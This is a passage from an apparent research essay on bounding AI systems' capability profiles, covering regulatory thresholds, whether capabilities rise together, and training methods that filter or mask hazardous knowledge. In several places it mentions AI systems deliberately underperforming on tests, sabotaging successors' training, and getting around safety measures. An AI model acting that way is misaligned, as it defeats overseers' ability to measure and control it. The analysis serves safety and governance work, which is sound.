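Once there are scales, a developer can write the bound. The following numbers are an invented illustration, not anyone's measured thresholds. Score each system from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, for reasoning (*R*), autonomy (*A*) and persuasion (*P*). Suppose that a system is dangerous in either of two cases:

- *R* is at least 8 and *A* is at least 7, so it can work out a harmful plan and carry it out alone.
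- *A* is at least 5 and *P* is at least 8, so it can go out and win people over without much supervision.

A laboratory assistant with the profile (9, 4, 2) is safe because its autonomy is too low for either case. A logistics agent with the profile (5, 8, 2), which reroutes deliveries by itself, is also safe because it is weak in both reasoning and persuasion.

The simplest bound would be one cap for each capability. To admit both systems, the caps would have to be at least 9 for reasoning, 8 for autonomy and 2 for persuasion. But those caps also admit a system at (9, 8, 2), which is dangerous. No single set of caps can therefore admit both of these safe systems. (The two systems might also reach (9, 8, 2) between them if they worked together.)

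A regulator could instead publish several sets of caps and require each system to meet every cap in at least one set. Each set defines a box in the space of profiles. In this example, raising a score never makes a system safer, so a box is safe if the profile with every score at its cap is safe.

To rule out the first case, a box needs *R* ≤ 7 or *A* ≤ 6. To rule out the second, it needs *A* ≤ 4 or *P* ≤ 7. Choosing one cap from each pair gives four possibilities:

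- *R* ≤ 7 and *A* ≤ 4
- *R* ≤ 7 and *P* ≤ 7
- *A* ≤ 6 and *A* ≤ 4, which is the same as *A* ≤ 4
- *A* ≤ 6 and *P* ≤ 7

*A* ≤ 4 rules out both cases by itself, so adding *R* ≤ 7 excludes only safe systems. That leaves three largest safe boxes.

Measured scores also contain errors. If a system's true level may be up to two points above its score, the regulator has to lower every cap by two points.

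| Caps if scores are exact | With a 2-point error | With a 3-point error |
|---|---|---|
| *A* ≤ 4 | *A* ≤ 2 | *A* ≤ 1 |
| *R* ≤ 7 and *P* ≤ 7 | *R* ≤ 5 and *P* ≤ 5 | *R* ≤ 4 and *P* ≤ 4 |
| *A* ≤ 6 and *P* ≤ 7 | *A* ≤ 4 and *P* ≤ 5 | *A* ≤ 3 and *P* ≤ 4 |

With a two-point error, both systems still barely fit. The laboratory assistant meets *A* ≤ 4 and *P* ≤ 5, and the logistics agent meets *R* ≤ 5 and *P* ≤ 5. With a three-point error, neither fits any of the boxes. Both systems are as safe as before, but nobody can show that they are. The interruptibility that Bagiński and Shovelain ask for matters most in this situation.

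In this example, 1,037 of the 1,331 possible profiles are safe. The largest safe box that one set of caps can define, *R* ≤ 7 and *P* ≤ 7, contains 704 of them. A regulator who allowed only that box would therefore exclude about a third of the safe profiles, including the laboratory assistant's.

Publishing every box becomes impractical as the list of dangerous combinations grows. With ten combinations of three capabilities each, there are 59,049 ways to choose one capability to cap from each combination, although many of the boxes would be redundant. It is easier to publish the ten combinations and require every system to stay below the dangerous level on at least one capability in each.

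### When one strength makes up for another weakness

Boxes can fail when capabilities compensate for one another, as in the earlier example where danger depends on the product of three levels. A sum is easier to compare with the boxes, so suppose a system is dangerous whenever *R* + *A* + *P* is at least 18. The laboratory assistant and the logistics agent each total 15, so both are still safe.

But the box with *R* ≤ 7 and *P* ≤ 7 has no cap on autonomy, so it admits (7, 10, 7), which totals 24 and is far into the dangerous region. The other two boxes also fail, because *A* ≤ 4 admits (10, 4, 10), and *A* ≤ 6 with *P* ≤ 7 admits (10, 6, 7). Under the new rule, a box is safe only if its three caps add up to 17 or less. There are 87 largest boxes of this kind, so it's much simpler to write the bound as *R* + *A* + *P* ≤ 17.

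The sum tolerates less measurement error. If each of the three scores is one point too low, a measured total of 15 is really 18, so an error of one point per score is enough to exclude both systems. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a system that deliberately did badly on its tests could score too low on all three.

A sum also requires more of the scales. For a rule such as "*A* at least 5 and *P* at least 8", higher numbers only have to mean more ability. To add scores together, one point of persuasion has to count for as much as one point of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tried to make their scales comparable by having each step up any scale represent an ability that about a tenth as many people have. But a one-in-ten-thousand talent for persuasion could be much more dangerous than an equally rare knowledge of history, so a regulator would also need evidence for how to weight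 the scores.

### Choosing dimensions and thresholds

The example assumed that reasoning, autonomy and persuasion were the right things to measure. Bagiński and Shovelain's examples show how hard that choice can be. They want an AI software engineer to write software well but be unable to introduce deliberate vulnerabilities. An assistant built into an operating system should know computers well, but not in a way that would let it get around its safety measures. A single scale for computer skill cannot express either requirement, because it measures wanted and feared skills together.

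Splitting such a scale might separate the two skills, but it also increases the number of combinations to consider. Eighteen scales give 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, so it is easy to leave one out of a list of forbidden combinations.

Suppose that in the example, systems with *R* at least 9 and *P* at least 6 are also dangerous, but nobody has noticed. The box *A* ≤ 4 and the box *A* ≤ 6 with *P* ≤ 7 both allow some of these systems. The box *R* ≤ 7 with *P* ≤ 7 happens to exclude them all.

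A developer can reduce this exposure by setting the caps near what the job needs instead of near the point where known dangers begin. Caps of 9, 4 and 2 would allow the laboratory assistant and rule out the unnoticed combination. Bagiński and Shovelain similarly consider any knowledge irrelevant to an AI surgeon's work probably undesirable. However, each job then needs its own bound, which someone has to revise whenever the job changes. Setting the caps this way also doesn't help with a capability that nobody measures.

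Thresholds are difficult to set because developers need the evidence before an accident happens. Aguirre wants any guarantee about an autonomous system to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He points to industries that already publish figures such as the average time between failures. Those industries can learn from many small failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, and collecting one would be too dangerous. A developer has to estimate the threshold from near misses, tests of separate parts of a dangerous task, and what people with similar skills have managed to do.

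The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, handles catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Zhou and colleagues had already complained that safety evaluations across the field refer to capability levels that nobody has defined or put on a scale.

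### Aguirre's tiers and compute caps

Of the written proposals, Aguirre's comes closest to a bound on combinations of capabilities. It sorts systems by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have in a strong form. A system's autonomy counts as strong if it acts alone or if someone could easily make it do so. Its intelligence counts as strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

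| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, with a permanent off switch and other specified protections |

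Even a system with all three properties could be legal under these rules if its developer provided a good enough safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

Counting strong properties treats every pair of them alike, so a less dangerous system can face stricter rules than a more dangerous one. Aguirre gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so its developer would have to register it. A narrow virology system that only answered questions would have one strong property and face lighter rules, although it could be much more dangerous if misused. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier.

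His only outright prohibition is on computation. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until an international agreement raised the limit. By his estimates, the speed limit equals the output of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No system had reached the training limit when he wrote. If a developer trained a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's computation would count too, so developers could not avoid the limit by copying abilities into a smaller system.

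Aguirre chose to cap computation because regulators can measure it far more easily than persuasion, though he calls it a very imperfect proxy for capability. A compute cap limits how much computation a developer uses, but not what the developer uses it for, so the same cap applies to a system that excels only at chemistry and one that excels only at manipulation. The cap also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, then after three years the same cap allows abilities that originally required eight times the capped amount. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the cap to compensate.

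Aguirre also wants to make the dangerous combination expensive by making developers liable for any harm caused by a system that is strong in all three properties, without anyone having to prove fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. To count as passive, a system would have to remain largely unable to act alone even after modest modification, so a model that becomes an agent once a simple program is built around it would not qualify.

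### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds mostly describe outcomes rather than abilities. The two for chemical and biological weapons are defined by what people could do with a model's help. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

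A threshold of this kind covers combinations that nobody has listed, because any profile that leads to the outcome counts. But a developer can't tell from it which ability to reduce. Producing and using a weapon, for example, takes scientific knowledge, planning and practical problem-solving, and weakness in any of them might keep a model below the threshold.

The threshold for misaligned AI explicitly combines several conditions. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for both autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems inside AI companies, because those systems could interfere with how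 their successors are trained and tested.

Reliance and access depend on how people use a system, so a developer can stay below this threshold by restricting the system's role without changing the model. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations also allow an early safety argument to rest mainly on the limits of a system's capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with such a claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

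A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

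Anthropic has changed this threshold. In March 2025, it had a lower level for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration. The July 2026 policy has no lower level, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add an earlier threshold that is easier to measure. Anthropic revised the thresholds for automated research and new weapons again between its last two risk reports. These changes may reflect better understanding, but a limit constrains a developer only weakly if the developer can rewrite it as its models approach it.

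A model that crosses any of these thresholds needs safeguards, and it may remain in use if they are good enough. For the lower weapons threshold, the safeguards include filters on what users can ask, checks on trusted users and security against theft of the model. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item relaying a *Financial Times* report, states that the company has since activated part of the policy.

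| Written bound | What it limits | What follows if a system crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tiers | The number of strong properties | Registration, audits and approval |
| Aguirre's compute caps | Training computation and running speed, separately | Prohibition until an agreement raises the cap |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds | The help a model gives towards one outcome | Safeguards |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | A combination of reliance, access, autonomy and subterfuge | A safety argument, with safeguards as needed |
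| Anthropic's research threshold | The effect of AI on research | A safety argument to a higher standard, with stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's first policy was stricter than its current one about safeguards that were not ready. According to GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations if other developers do not. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that this abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

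If that defence is right, a firm prohibition has to come from someone who can impose it on every developer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a law. It would let regulators block training, internal use and commercial release when they judge the risks unacceptable, and it would limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI. To apply the law consistently, regulators would need a rule for deciding when a risk is unacceptable, which could include a list of dangerous combinations of capabilities.

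## Do AI capabilities rise together or come apart?

A regulator can write a bound that allows strong chemistry skills and forbids strong persuasion skills, but the bound is useful only if developers can build a system with that profile. Much of the evidence on this comes from comparing the test scores of many models.

If every model that does well on one test also does well on all the others, a single number describes each model almost completely. To see how close real models come to this, researchers use principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. Then they find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If it accounts for 80% of the variance in the table, a single number captures most of the differences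 between the models' scores.

The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

Five unrelated tests would give 20%. A share of 90% on five tests means a correlation of almost 0.9.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families, using tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, so a model that scored high on it did well on most of them. The second mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third programming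 alone. Within each family, every tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount.

Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through tasks in many steps, from weaker models' scores on simple tests. Programming ability mattered most to the prediction, so a developer may struggle to build an AI software engineer that writes excellent code but can't do much on its own.

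Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later repeated the analysis on newer and harder tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance. That is well below 80%, but Epoch AI used more varied tests, so one component had more variation to explain. A second component is borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than it is.

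Epoch AI also measured how similarly each pair of 17 benchmarks ranks AI models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings are almost as similar across benchmarks of different abilities as across benchmarks of similar ones.

When correlations are this high, few models do much better on one test than on another. If scores on two tests followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.73, about one model in 300 would score at least two standard deviations higher on the first test than on the second, compared with about one in 13 if the tests were unrelated.

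### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that recent models are becoming less uniform. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had complete results on five tests, and among those models the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four tests.

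| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when developers started releasing models that reason at length before answering. If this kind of training makes abilities less correlated, that is good news for bounding. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. (With three models, the first component accounts for at least half the variance whatever the scores are.) The newest models also scored near full marks on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them were mostly noise. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

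Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that the remainders have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. However, the calculation produces a figure like this automatically. The five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25.

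After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). This suggests two loose groups of skills, though the evidence comes from only nineteen models.

### Why correlated scores don't settle the question

The scores of AI models on different capabilities might rise together because customers want all of those capabilities, even if developers could build a model with only some of them. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better stereos than cheap ones because their buyers want both, though a manufacturer could fit excellent brakes and no stereo.

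Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want them all. Test scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed a steady upward trend over time from each of his five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

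Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard. After allowing for each model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The remaining correlation could still come from other advantages that help on every task, such as more or better training data.

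Kearns argues that the large general factor in earlier studies mostly reflects model size. A standard analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's own method, which includes model size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, gave two main factors with 41% and 36%. But leaving out size while keeping the S-shape gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The split into two factors therefore came from how the method treats scores and had little to do with size.

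Other researchers disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors and another found only one. It argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people.

Epoch AI's widely used capabilities index can't settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which places every model and every test on a single scale from the start. The evidence for a single dimension is that actual scores stay close to the scale's predictions, but they would do so in either of the worlds Epoch AI describes.

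The tests also omit many of the capabilities a bound would limit. The tests weighted most heavily in Epoch AI's general component cover science, mathematics, programming, games and puzzles. None measures persuasion, so the correlation between their scores is weak evidence about whether an AI that excels at chemistry must also be persuasive.

Bounding could work even if capabilities were perfectly correlated. The drug-discovery system described earlier needs level 8 in chemistry to be useful, and at that level it is dangerous if its persuasion reaches 5. Suppose every model starts at level 2 in both, and each further level of chemistry brings 0.4 of a level of persuasion. A model at level 8 in chemistry would then be at only 4.4 in persuasion, so it would be both useful and safe. If each further level of chemistry brought 0.6 of a level instead, persuasion would reach 5.6 and the system would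 be dangerous.

A developer needs to know how much improving one ability improves another. Principal component analysis loses this information when it rescales every test to the same spread.

### Does training in one field carry over to others?

The cleanest way to measure whether capabilities rise together is to give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and see what else improves compared with an untouched copy. Comparing released models is less reliable because they differ in many ways at once.

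Epoch AI's second component is this rougher kind of evidence. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and that this work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The component was barely distinguishable from noise, and the highest- and lowest-scoring models date from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe current models.

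Developers' spending also suggests that AI capabilities can improve separately. They pay heavily for training material tailored to particular industries, which would make less sense if progress in one field brought progress everywhere. Epoch AI adds that such training might still carry over very well to other fields, in which case developers would get broader improvements than they intended.

Transfer looks much stronger between neighbouring fields. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can secure important software. Anthropic had not released the model publicly, but reported that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

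Anthropic says that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix weaknesses in it, and calls this model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability". SecurityWeek quotes the company crediting "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic also reports a "striking leap" over the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on many other benchmarks.

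The explanation is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program and understanding how the program works are closely related. But even without targeted security training, the model may still have learned about hacking from its data, because public code and text contain many descriptions of vulnerabilities and their fixes. To find out how much of the skill came from coding ability alone, someone would have to train a comparable model without that material.

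Epoch AI mentions a claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, two companies reached similar hacking ability with general-purpose models. Broad gains in capability would explain that, but so would similar training data or both companies choosing to work on security.

A developer who builds a model that is outstanding at programming should therefore expect it to be good at hacking too, unless the developer acts to prevent it. The Mythos case is much weaker evidence about pairs of capabilities that share fewer skills, such as chemistry and persuasion.

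### Have the gaps of early 2025 closed?

When Bagiński and Shovelain proposed Bounded AI, they pointed to odd gaps in what the models of the time could do. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly, even after someone taught it how during the conversation. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, failed to add four-digit numbers. In one attempt, it worked for four minutes and gave correct answers to five unrelated three-digit sums instead.

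Bagiński and Shovelain gave more weight to a comparison between o1 and the older GPT-4o. The o1 line was better at reasoning but slightly worse on some language tasks. They took this as a sign that, for a model of a given effective size, gaining competence in one domain means losing some in another. They also wondered whether the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones.

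These examples show that training can produce strange gaps, but developers have since replaced the models, so the gaps may no longer exist. Even at the time, the gaps would have made poor bounds, because a model that can write and run a short program can play perfect tic-tac-toe and add numbers of any length.

Bagiński and Shovelain also observed that language models had so far had little effect on the economy. People still had to do a lot of work to make a knowledgeable model useful for a practical task it was not trained for. They cited the view that the models had not yet done anything important. That view no longer holds, because finding thousands of serious flaws in software that most of the world uses is clearly important. They warned that the models' limits might not last, and suggested that developers could later create such limits on purpose.

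Models' abilities are still uneven by human standards. Most people solve simple visual puzzles easily and can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Krakauer cites a definition of artificial general intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which requires a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They base it on a psychological theory that divides intelligence into broad and narrow abilities.

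A Bounded AI would fall short of that definition by design, because it would stay below an ordinary adult in at least some abilities. But falling short of the definition doesn't guarantee safety, because a system could do poorly on visual puzzles and still be far better than any human at planning, persuasion and computer engineering.

### One algorithm or many skills?

Some alignment researchers expect, on theoretical grounds, that capabilities will rise together. They think general intelligence is a single algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. They compare it to universality in computers. A machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program, while a machine that falls just short cannot. Similarly, a generally intelligent mind could form concepts for any subject, including unfamiliar ones, and use them to make plans. Such minds would still differ in speed,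 knowledge and practice.

If this is right, the safe and useful zone contains no systems that can do original research. Opening a new field of mathematics requires inventing concepts and solving problems that nobody has solved. A system that can do that could also work out how to deceive people, even if its makers had removed everything it knew about deception. Systems without this ability could be bounded safely but would discover little. Skade's remark that it seems hard to get narrow ability without general ability is a milder version of this argument.

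The comparison with computers gives little support to the idea of a sudden jump in ability. Ordinary computers became universal decades ago, and programmers have combined them with planning methods in many ways without getting anything like human intelligence. So a system can be universal in principle without being very intelligent.

Being able to learn something is also very different from having learned it. People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet they take years to become aeronautical engineers, and many never become persuasive. An AI laboratory assistant that had to work out human psychology from a few exchanges with its reviewers might take long enough for someone to notice, though a fast system with a good memory could leave little time for that. The single-algorithm view therefore doesn't make bounding impossible, but it does make interruptibility and limits on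 what a system can learn during use more important.

The opposing view is that capability consists of many learned skills, some of them very abstract. A model that has learned a hundred board games may pick up another easily because the new game resembles some of the others. A system with enough overlapping skills would look general without having a central algorithm. If this is right, a developer could leave out a skill by not training it, although related skills might supply part of it.

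Epoch AI suggests testing which view is closer to the truth by devising a benchmark for an unusual ability that no model has been trained on, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in the deep world, but there would be little reason to expect this in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which abilities would be unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which distorts the choice of tests.

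Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Scores on different mental tests correlate, and Krakauer reports that the first component, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Some theorists explain *g* by a single cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Scores would then correlate even without a single underlying ability. The same explanation could apply to AI models, so even a very strong general factor would not prove that one algorithm underlies their capabilities.

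Bagiński and Shovelain ask whether dyslexia, dysgraphia and dyscalculia, which impair reading, writing and arithmetic but leave general intelligence intact, are a good analogy for an AI with deliberately uneven capabilities. These conditions show that a generally able mind can be weak in one area. But reading and arithmetic are fairly narrow skills, while persuasion draws on language, planning and knowledge of people, all of which a useful system may need for other purposes. An AI with access to tools could also make up for a missing skill, much as someone with dyslexia can listen to a recording of a book.

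## How can training hold one capability down and keep the rest?

Models trained on text about all kinds of subjects tend to become good at most things together, so a developer who wants a model to be excellent at chemistry but poor at something else usually has to create the weakness on purpose. One option is data filtering, or removing text on a subject before training starts. Another is to train on that text but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can later delete. A third is unlearning, or changing a finished model so that it loses the knowledge.

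To judge any of these methods, a developer needs to know how much of the unwanted ability remains, how much useful ability was lost, and how quickly further training, often called fine-tuning, brings the unwanted ability back. This speed matters because anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can fine-tune it, and the developer's own later updates might restore the ability by accident.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

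*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning certain facts about dual-use biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter has two stages. A simple program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then selects which of the others to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that contains at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

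O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no overall decline in unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

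The removal also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still resisted relearning it. The best safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands. They think a shortage of good text on the subject may be a bigger obstacle, since collecting it takes money and expert help. They also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions about the subject.

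Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a "medium" size model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the model's margin over guessing. The unfiltered model was barely better than chance, so the experiment had little room to show a larger effect. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

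They also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still make a poor filter. A large language model with written instructions about what to flag was the most accurate classifier on their artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the remaining data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

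AI companies filter their data but publish few details. OpenAI's documentation for a model with downloadable parameters, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document from the training data also removes the useful text in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

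The researchers labelled the tokens using an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that showed some medical activity. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label all the training text. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token in the input.

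Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Filtering out whole documents reduced medical ability less for the same loss in biology.

They also estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does. For the largest filtered model, it was about 1/7,000 of the computation that model had used, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. But the models in the study differ in computation by a factor of only about 100, so the 1/7,000 estimate seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model they trained. The method has a clear advantage over document filtering, but the exact size of that advantage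 is uncertain.

A possible objection to filtering is that a model has to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

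Rathi and Radford think the filtered models learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing. The models had trouble with finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions about a whole subject missing from its training data, but probably not to help with one part of that subject and refuse another.

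### Confining a subject to a removable part

Filters miss some text, and training on that text changes parameters throughout the model. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, reduces this problem by confining what the model learns from a chosen kind of text to a chosen part of the network. Training uses gradients to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. When the model trains on the chosen kind of text, gradient routing blocks these changes outside the chosen part.

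Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and named their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups:

- For text clearly about the subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part changes.
- For text clearly about something else, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
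- For text they are unsure about, they train the whole network in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which deletes what it has learned.

They tried this to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU, a well-known unlearning method, to an ordinary model. Then they fine-tuned every model on biology until it matched the ordinary model's performance.

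| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to bring it back |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking lasted as long as the stricter filter, and the masked model kept more knowledge of related subjects. Its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. This slight weakness may explain a little of its durability. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this weakness, the masked model's advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

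A separate experiment tested masking with some labels missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

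The reserved part had already specialised in Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. Researchers call this absorption. It was stronger in larger models, although even the largest in this experiment was tiny by current standards.

### Switching several subjects on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. Text on virology, for example, passes through the general network and the virology module, and always updates the module. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off. Four subjects give 16 possible versions of one model, which comes close to letting the developer choose a capability profile.

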